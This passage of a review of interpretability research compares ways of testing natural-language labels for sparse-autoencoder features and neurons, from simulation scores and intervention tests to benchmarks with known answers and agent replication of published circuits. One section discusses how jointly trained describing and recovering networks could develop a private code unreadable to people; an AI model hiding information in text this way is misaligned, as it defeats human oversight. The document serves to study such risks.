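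The best version agreed with the reference on 52.3% of features that passed the normal filter and 56.1% of those that passed a stricter one. Before training, the model agreed on less than 2%, so it had learned to get some information from the directions. But Qwen counted two labels as agreeing if one included the other, so "animals" would count as a match for "dogs". The results also don't cover the many features that failed the filter.

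Trained explainers can sometimes write better labels than the ones they were trained on. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the feature's activation always peaked on the word "forever". Meng and colleagues' explainer labeled it "forever". This is possible because unrelated mistakes in the training labels give the explainer no consistent error to learn. But if the training labels are consistently too broad, the explainer will learn to write broad labels.

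Li and colleagues found that comparing labels with reference labels can hide such improvements. They examined 100 labels that the judge had given the lowest possible score for similarity to the reference. Poor reference labels accounted for about 44% of these cases and ordinary mistakes by the explainer for about 28%. Most of the rest involved features that fire too rarely to describe well, or mistakes by the judge. For a feature that fires on phrases such as "rather than", the reference label was about computational processes, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

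On simulation, the trained explainer averaged 0.45, slightly above the reference labels' 0.43. The judge had learned to predict activations from Neuronpedia labels, so the small lead could mean that the new labels were more accurate, or that they were closer to the typical wording the judge had learned to use.

### Training on the feature's own response

*SAEExplainer* depends less on the reference labels because its second stage uses the subject model's activations. The explainer writes six labels for each feature, and another language model writes four texts to fit each label. A label's reward is the feature's highest activation across its four texts. Training then makes the explainer more likely to write the winning label than one with a lower reward.

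This reward favors narrow labels, which is the opposite bias to the usual scores. For a feature that fires on all river names, the label "the Danube" could get the full reward, because texts written from it would activate the feature and none would test the Rhine or the Nile. The results of an experiment that varied the number of candidate labels from two to ten are consistent with this bias. With more candidates, texts written from the labels activated the feature more often, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the output. *SAEExplainer* attributes this to selection for high activation, which makes the labels narrower.

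The second stage also drops features for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation. The explainer therefore gets no further training on the features it explains worst.

Even so, the training made the labels more useful to people. For each of 50 features, three annotators used a label to decide which of two similar texts activated the feature. They chose correctly for an average of 43.7 features with *SAEExplainer*'s labels, 40.7 with labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would average 25. The activating texts all produced high activations, though, so the test would not detect whether a label fails to describe the feature's weaker activations.

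### Do models explain themselves best?

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model is better than others at explaining its own features. They trained five models to label features of Llama 3.1 8B, and then tested them on whole activations as well, which they had not seen in training. Models with a different internal format needed an adapter to convert the subject model's activations into their own. All scores are on a scale up to 100:

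| Explainer | Similarity to reference | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained adapter at the start | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adapter trained in advance | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

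The subject model did better than Qwen and learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final similarity score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations.

At least for features, the results suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that much of the subject model's advantage comes from a shared internal format. Llama 3 8B, a separate but closely related model, did as well as the subject model. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well once its adapter had learned to match the two models' activations. The subject model's lead on whole activations is harder to explain this way, although the adapter may still have been losing information.

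### From activations to text and back

Another approach uses no reference labels or judges. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation in words and another to recover the activation from the description. Each description covers everything active at one token, rather than a single feature. Both networks start as copies of the subject model, which was an Anthropic Claude model in the main experiments.

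If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the recovered one and $\bar{h}$ the average over many texts, the score is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

This is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a network that always outputs the average. At 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of that network's.

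Both networks first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each token, and their score reaches 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage, the describing network earns more reward when the other network recovers the activation more accurately, while the recovering network learns from the new descriptions. The score then rises to 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the descriptions also become more informative. Some gains are small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

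A high score proves that the description contains information the recovering network can use, but not that the sentences are true or that a person would learn the same things from them. The two networks train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the description might use "large" when the user seems angry and "big" otherwise. A reader wouldn't notice, and ten such choices could distinguish $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. In some early runs that skipped the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising.

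Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order, but it can't rule out one that depends on content. For example, if the describing network mentioned horses whenever the subject model was uncertain, the French translation would still mention horses.

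A more immediate problem is that the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the passage never mentions. The recovering network can use the name as a clue to the general subject, but a reader is misinformed. Deleting false claims related to the passage damaged recovery more than deleting unrelated false claims, though less than deleting true ones. These differences were noisy, so the recovery score is only a weak check on any one claim.

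The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as recovery improved, so a higher score is no reason to trust the details more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

This check works only for claims about the input text. Claims about what the model is planning or believes have no passage to compare them with, so they need other evidence. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training examples with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

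In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The team edited the description to replace the rabbit and its carrots with a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

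## Testing labels with new inputs and interventions

The rabbit experiment tested a description by changing the subject model's activations and reading what the model wrote next. Researchers can test feature labels the same way, or they can write new texts that fit a label and measure whether the feature fires on them. Both methods test the label against the subject model's response to something new rather than against stored snippets. But a language model usually writes the new texts or reads the output, so the test can still be partly circular.

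### Four measures of one label

FADE, the framework of Puri and colleagues, gives each label four scores. GPT-4o mini did the writing and reading in most of their experiments.

For the clarity score, GPT-4o mini writes texts that fit the label, and the software computes an AUC, as in PRISM, by comparing the feature's activations on them with those on random natural texts. The score is

$$\text{clarity} = |2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$$

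An AUC of 0.8 gives a clarity of 0.6, and an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level, gives 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that responds to a concept by becoming less active can also score well.

Responsiveness and purity use natural texts with a range of activation strengths. GPT-4o mini rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept, and the software drops the ambiguous ones. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining texts, comparing those that express the concept with those that don't. Purity is the average precision on the same texts, which is high when nearly all of the most strongly activating texts express the concept.

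Faithfulness measures the feature's effect. The subject model continues random texts while the software sets the feature to various strengths, and GPT-4o mini judges which continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share that do so with the feature switched off, and $R_{\max}$ the largest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 5% of continuations with the feature off and in 24% at the best setting, the score is $0.19/0.95 = 0.20$.

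One example is a feature that fires on the idiom "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word. Clarity is low because texts written from the label mostly use the word outside the idiom. This is the same error as labelling "don't stop" as "stop", and it is detectable with clarity because the test texts come from the label instead of the corpus.

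The table gives average scores for 1,000 units from one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Units | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Written for the study | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Written for the study | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Written for the study | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
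| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Labels for SAE features had higher purity than labels for neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of features whose labels were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce activating texts. They suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. The comparison may slightly favor neurons, though, because a neuron has some activation on every text, and its label scores higher even if the neuron is only slightly more active on the texts written from that label. An SAE feature doesn't activate at all unless the text is close to its trigger.

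They also examined the labels that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

The faithfulness scores are harder to interpret. The same Neuronpedia labels averaged 0.17 in one comparison and 0.21 in another, so small differences mean little. Labels based on the tokens a feature promotes scored higher, at 0.29, but their clarity was only 0.38. A label can be right about a feature's effect and still score low, because FADE gives no credit for suppressing a concept. A high score can also mislead, because FADE doesn't check that the altered text still makes sense, so a model that repeats one word endlessly could count as a success.

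GPT-4o mini contributes to all four scores. It has the most influence on responsiveness and purity, where its ratings decide which texts contain the concept. If it interprets a vague label the same way the explainer did, the label will seem more accurate than it would to a person. However, GPT-4o's labels scored 0.61 for clarity, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4o mini's own and 0.54 for those of Llama 3.3 70B, so GPT-4o mini didn't simply favour its own labels.

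### When the test texts are too easy

The clarity test doesn't use a judge to rate the label, and the mistakes it can expose no longer depend on the corpus. Its weak point is the model that writes the texts. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* asks for varied sentences, but also says that each should "unambiguously match the feature description". A model that follows the second instruction will tend to write typical examples.

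Suppose a feature fires only on the word "regret" and its label is "expressions of regret". If eight of ten test sentences contain the word, the feature fires on those eight and the label looks good. The label would fail on sentences such as "If only I had called her", but the test contains few of them. A second model from another company may well produce the same obvious examples.

Texts written from a label can't show what the label leaves out. If a feature responds to all river names but is labeled "the Danube", texts about the Danube will still activate it, so the test won't reveal that the label is too narrow. FADE therefore needs a purity measure, which checks whether the feature activates only on the labeled concept.

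People can write texts that are less likely to confirm a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B on words and phrases. One feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Another, labeled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself but did on "cup of poison". A model asked to write sentences about coffee would be unlikely to reveal either mistake. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so the cases don't indicate how common such errors are.

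### Features that stay silent on similar texts

When a feature doesn't fire on a text written from its label, the label may be wrong, or the feature may miss some texts it should fire on. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities by testing the feature without using its label. They give GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short snippets that activate a feature and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

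In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the snippets in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this is because some labels were too general.

The main experiment used an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. From 10,000 sampled features, the team kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 snippets and fired on at least 90% of the shortened snippets. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

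Some of the 82 may be there by chance, since each feature had only ten texts. A feature that fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or below about 3% of the time. It would score 0.2 or below less than 0.01% of the time, so chance can't explain the 23.

Ordinary detection scores don't reveal when a feature fires on only some of the inputs its label describes, for the same reason that they don't reveal when a label is too broad. If a feature fires on a random half of all mentions of watermelons, the label "watermelons" still scores close to 1. A researcher who used a similarly unreliable feature to find harmful requests would miss many of them, even if the feature's examples looked clear.

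People checked whether the new texts were bad imitations of a feature's examples. They rated texts that had failed to activate the feature alongside snippets that did activate it, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 activating snippets, and rated only one failed text as unrelated. The new texts weren't copies, since they shared runs of five or more tokens with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with one another.

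This test removes the label and the judge, but GPT-4.1-mini still has to infer what the snippets have in common, as the explainer does. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on words ending in "-ine", most of them drugs, the model might write about aspirin and ibuprofen, and the feature wouldn't fire. People who also missed the spelling pattern would agree that the new texts matched the snippets. The feature would then seem unreliable even though it follows the spelling rule perfectly. Low sensitivity shows that the apparent concept is wrong or incomplete as a guide to the feature, but not whether a better description exists.

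Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The filter removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest, so these averages describe only the more common features that don't depend on long contexts.

### Swapping one neuron's value

A feature or neuron may respond to a concept without the model making any use of that response. Huang and colleagues, who had found that many of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons were inaccurate, also tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They used interchange interventions, which they explain with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron labelled as representing years:

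1. The software runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's value.
2. It runs the model on "The year after 2023 is", replaces the neuron's value with the recorded one, and lets the rest of the computation continue.
3. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

Let $s$ be the source prompt, $b$ the base prompt and $z$ the value of neuron $a$ on $s$. The swap succeeds if

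$$\text{output}\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \text{output}\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with the neuron's value replaced. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

The team chose tasks that GPT-2 XL already solved, such as naming capitals, choosing verb tenses and converting miles to kilometres, and used 256 pairs of prompts for each. They ranked the neurons in each layer by GPT-4's confidence in a relevant label, then swapped growing shares of them, starting from the top. For comparison, they also ranked the neurons at random and by how closely their activity followed the relevant words.

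Neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where the labels did better than chance but much worse than ranking neurons by activity. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

In this test, researchers choose the task and software checks whether the model produced the expected word, so no language model writes the items or judges the answers. Of the tests here, it avoids the circularity most completely, but it needs a task with a known answer for each concept. Such a task is easy to think of for the concept "years" and much harder for "expressions of regret".

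### Why one neuron may have no visible effect

A model may represent years or capitals even when tests of single neurons find no effect, because it may spread the information over many neurons. Suppose the model's score for "2024" is 5 points higher than its score for "2001", and 100 neurons each carry part of the information about the year. Swapping any one of them reduces the lead by 0.1. After one swap the lead is 4.9 and the answer is still 2024. After 51 swaps it is −0.1 and the answer is 2001. Each neuron contributes, but a test that swaps one neuron at a time and records only the final answer gives every neuron a score of zero.

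The results fit this account. Swapping all the neurons in a layer had strong effects, especially in the first layer, while later layers had an effect only when the team changed several in a row. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the relevant words accounted for 80% of the effect. The comparison between rankings is stronger evidence against GPT-4's labels than the result for single neurons, because groups of neurons with a causal role existed and the labels were little help in finding them.

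SAEs are supposed to gather such scattered information into single features, so changing one feature is a fairer test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ran this test on two Pythia models without using a language model as explainer or judge. Each feature's label was the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. The experiment removed the feature's contribution and measured how much worse the model became at predicting that token and others. A label counted as supported if the loss in prediction was significantly greater for its own token than for the others.

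Of 405 strongly associated features, 45% had causal support, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The associations are clearly informative, but more than half lacked causal support. The share with causal support ranged from 24% in an early layer of the smaller model to 58% in a later layer of the larger one.

Some of the unsupported labels may still be right. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, argues that removing a feature understates its role when other features carry the same information. The study amplifies and suppresses features instead, but acknowledges that this pushes the model's activations outside their normal range.

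### Correct about the trigger, wrong about the effect

The feature fires on "primary" but makes the model write "school" because the model's task is to predict the next token, not to repeat the current one. The label "the word 'primary'" correctly describes what activates the feature but is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Ronge and colleagues got less predictable results when they amplified features. A feature labelled as being about pigeons "and airborne topics" fired on "Racing Pigeon", but when they amplified it and asked for an example of a bird, the model's answer was "American Robin" at all three strengths they tried. Amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength.

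*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research, found the same gap in features chosen by agents. Many were much more active on the target concept than on other text, but only a small fraction reliably changed what the model wrote. In a test with Portuguese, the features chosen by Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and two other models had no relevant effect on any of six prompts. They might still affect other prompts, since *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) argues that a feature's influence depends on the context.

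Choosing features by their measured effects helps. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the highest output scores, which don't require a language model judge, their steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Their claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares these results with lower scores from an earlier study. A language model still graded the steered texts, and Arad and colleagues suggest that unstable grading may be one reason their unfiltered scores differed from the earlier ones.

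*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that successful steering identifies a way to control the output but doesn't establish that the model normally uses the same direction to represent the concept.

### A judge that reads the altered text

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for labels that describe an effect. They take prompts that end at a token on which the feature fires, and the subject model writes up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then reads each text followed by a statement that it contains "an amplified amount of" something. The software measures how likely the judge finds the label as the end of that sentence. If $z$ is the label, $i$ a text written under the intervention and $g$ a normal one, the score is

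$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. If the label's probability rises from 0.001 after the normal text to 0.008 after the altered one, that prompt contributes $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$.

A very strong intervention could make any feature look easy to describe by forcing the model to write the same word every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the intervention until it changes the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount, and compare features only when that amount is the same. Labels for features from a trained SAE scored higher than labels for features from a random SAE or labels shuffled between features.

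The subtraction removes one kind of bias, because a label to which the judge gives a high probability after any text gains nothing. But the judge still has to recognise the concept in a few words of output, and the same Llama model wrote the labels from lists of the tokens that the intervention made more likely. A vague phrase can therefore still score well if the model uses it the same way when labelling and judging. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, since even a vague label usually fits its own feature better than a random label does.

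In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores. Each feature had two labels. The fuzzing score was for a label based on the texts that activate the feature, and the intervention score was for a label based on the feature's effects. The result shows that some features with poor fuzzing scores have effects that a label can describe, so a researcher who discarded every feature below a fuzzing threshold would lose them. It doesn't show that labels with good fuzzing scores are wrong about effects, because the intervention scores were for different labels.

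## Testing against known answers, human experts or no labels at all

New texts and interventions can show that a label is wrong, but there is no correct label to compare it with, because nobody knows in advance what a feature in a real network does. Some researchers have therefore built test cases with known answers, or used answers that people had already worked out. Others have dropped the label and tested only whether a feature's snippets visibly belong together.

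### Programs built to be explained

In 2023, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues released *FIND*, a benchmark of 2,275 small programs that imitate parts of a neural network. Of these, 1,000 work on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 on words. The explainer has to describe what a program does by running it on inputs of its choice, without seeing the code.

The word programs most resemble neural features. Some return a high value for words related to a concept, such as road transport. Others look up facts, such as a country's capital, and may have a built-in exception, such as returning "undefined" for South America. Both kinds use the language model Vicuna-13B to produce their answers. In a concept program, Vicuna answers 1 if the input word is related to the concept and 0 if not. The program returns $s = p_1/(p_0+p_1)$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna gives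 to answering 1 and 0.

For numbers and strings, the explainer also writes code, and software checks whether the code gives the right outputs. To grade a description in words, a judge reads it with three examples, one from the program and two from other programs, and picks the one that fits. The judge answers ten such questions for each program, and random guessing would score 0.33.

GPT-4 wrote accurate code for 33% of the number programs and 23% of the string programs, yet its descriptions of string programs scored 0.82 on the multiple-choice test. The gap is partly because code has to match exactly, but also because an incomplete description can pass the multiple-choice test. For example, one program turns "apple" into "flppa" by moving the last letter one step along the alphabet and then reversing the word. The description "reverses the word" omits the letter change, but it is enough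 to choose "flppa" over "APPLE" or "bpple".

GPT-4 nearly always missed the built-in exceptions, yet its descriptions of programs with exceptions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of programs without them. Only two of the ten questions concern the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 0.87 on average, from eight correct answers and two guesses. A test can therefore be as lenient towards broad labels as detection is, even when the answer is known. Overall, the best system failed to describe 48% of the programs adequately.

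That figure is for 2023 models and depends on which inputs the explainer tried. When GPT-4 chose its own starting words, it began with ones such as "apple" and "car", which don't help identify a program for arachnids. When it was given ten starting words, two of them related to the concept, its score on concept programs rose from 0.56 to 0.89.

The known answers are not always right either. The hiking program averaged only 0.38 on words that people associated with hiking, while the art program averaged 0.46 on words chosen for other concepts. A faithful description of either program would not match the known answer. Most programs worked better, with averages of 0.85 on related words and 0.08 on the others.

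The judge was a version of Vicuna trained on descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs' code. A comparison with people suggests that this training didn't make it favour GPT-4's phrasing. Three people answered the same questions for samples of the word programs, and their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the judge's. On concept programs, people gave GPT-4's descriptions a slightly higher average score than the judge did, 0.71 against 0.66.

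A benchmark like this tests explainers but not the labels of real features, which may have no short description. Known answers inside real networks are rare. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the final layer of image classifiers, where each neuron stands for a named class, but this method provides no known answers for earlier layers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial activations with known features. These can test SAEs but not labels, because the features have no names.

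### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used existing human annotations of images as the answer key. The annotations cover 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, in the CUB collection of bird photographs and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The team trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the annotations, as measured by the F1 score.

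An SAE may divide one concept among several features. Suppose 100 images show a striped breast, and one feature fires on 50 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. If another feature fires on 40 of the remaining 50, the pair scores 0.95. The method therefore builds a small group of features, one at a time, each time adding the feature that best covers the images still unmatched. It stops when the F1 score no longer improves or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

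A match could still be a coincidence, for example if a feature responds to the background in which striped birds usually appear. To check this, the team had an image generator change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score for these pairs is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

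where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the features matched to the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If an edit makes a solid breast striped, the "striped" features should switch on and the "solid" ones off, for a score of $1-(-1)=2$. If neither group responds, the score is 0.

A metric of interpretability should fall when the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an SAE that still had its random starting weights, and with random activations:

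| Metric | What it measures | Result without training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement with human annotations | Clear drop |
| TAPAScore | Response to edited images | Falls to nearly zero |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a feature | Little change |
| FMS | How well a predictor can relate features to attributes | Little change on birds, drop on scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together after encoding | Drop for random activations, but a rise for the untrained SAE |

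The comparison slightly disadvantages MS and FMS, which were meant for individual features, not for averages over a whole SAE. Even so, a high average MS is not evidence that an SAE has learned anything. A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match, so when comparing dictionaries, the team subtracts the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

A feature could agree with the annotations and still respond wrongly to edits. For one type of SAE trained on birds, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 features, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature matched to "sports ball" shows how this can happen. The four images that activated it most strongly were all about tennis, but one had no ball in it.

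The annotations sometimes lack the concept that a feature represents. Features matched to orange upperparts fired strongly on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to represent orange in general, but the annotations list colours only by body part. Mu and Andreas had the same problem with vertical rails. The edited images are also imperfect. In a blind check, people rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted. Features matched to attributes that the edit should have left unchanged still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes.

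### How much carries over to text

The comparison with an untrained SAE is just as easy to run on text, where SAEs trained on random networks also do well on the usual metrics. But Klotz and colleagues did not test detection, fuzzing or simulation, so their results can't show how those scores would behave. Their SAEs also had at most 4,096 features and encoded each image as a whole, whereas a text SAE can have a million features and encodes each token separately.

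The main obstacle to testing labels against known answers is that text has no complete answer key. People can mark stripes and umbrellas in a picture, but nobody has comparable annotations for text that cover tone, grammar, spelling and the words likely to come next. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) avoids the problem by using concepts that pair a word with its position in a sentence, such as "actor" as the subject. These concepts have clear answers, but they cover only a small part of what features might represent.

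Broader answer keys for text tend to come from language models, which makes the test circular again. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, treats a language model judge's classification of documents as the ground truth and computes F1 scores for features by comparing their activity with that classification.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of 33,732 concepts, drawn from 6.6 million documents, that could in principle serve as an annotation list. The same model, Mistral Small 3.1, tagged the texts, rated how well groups of tags fitted together and named the groups. The paper acknowledges that a model judge can't establish whether people would recognise the resulting concepts, and tests this in a separate study with people.

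### Repeating what experts found

Another possible answer key is published research on circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce six such analyses. Experts had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups and described what each group did. Most of the components were attention heads, which move information between tokens.

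In one task, the model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary". Experts had already found attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component by viewing its attention, projecting its output onto the vocabulary and replacing its activations with those from another prompt. It then described each component and grouped those with similar roles. GPT-5, the judge, matched each description to one of the published ones.

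The agent seemed to do well, though it seldom matched the experts perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one pass, also seemed to do well. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, often to test its ideas on new prompts, but it did not consistently score higher than the simpler system.

Matching a description to a short list can also be easy. A task about comparing years has only two published groups, one containing all the attention heads and the other all the MLPs. A description can therefore be matched to the right group if it reveals which type of component it concerns.

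Memorisation of published results is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the "Mary and John" task without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed the heads in four of the six published groups. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, rarely used the published terms and still made mistakes, so its output gave little sign that it had memorised part of the circuit. For another task, Claude did not recall the published findings but guessed a similar mechanism from one example.

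To see how much Claude relied on the evidence, the team mixed each experimental result with a randomly reordered copy:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{reordered result}$$

Accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels and fell substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7. Memory alone therefore can't explain the results, though it could have helped, because a model that remembers the answer needs less evidence to confirm it. The stability at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or careful reading. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name, $\alpha=0.6$ reduces this to about 0.32 and moves 0.48 to a random token. But only the random token changes from prompt to prompt, so a careful reader could find the pattern without remembering it.

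### When the published label is doubtful

The experts' answers were not always reliable. In Pythia-160M, researchers had described head 2.6 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. That is probably far more than chance, since there are usually many earlier tokens to attend to, so the label has some basis. But an agent that reported the inconsistency could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts' label, even though its answer was more accurate.

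Another published group contains 40 "value fetcher" heads in LLaMA-7B. In a task about which object is in which box, these heads are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the last token position. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object in more than half of 500 examples. One head did so in only 2% of them. Some of these heads may contribute in another way, but the published description doesn't fit them well individually.

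Expert labels can therefore be wrong as an answer key, just as they can score below machine labels when a language model grades them.

### Swapping heads that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change what the model predicts. The software exchanges the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what they write (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

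$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change after each swap.

A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, the score is 0.5. The averages for five of the tasks were:

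| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| "Mary and John", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the test measures shared function. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also agreed more with the experts' groupings. For the Pythia circuit, which includes the doubtful previous-token head, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

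This test uses no judge, so a judge's memory can't affect the score, but it grades only how the agent groups the heads. An agent that sorted the heads correctly but described every group wrongly would score the same as one that also described them correctly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also seem interchangeable, even if they did different things. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

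### Finding the snippet that doesn't belong

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by Paulo and Belrose, removes the label. In their intruder test, the judge sees five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The judge has to pick the intruder, which a random guess would do 20% of the time. All four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the score is an average over the tenths.

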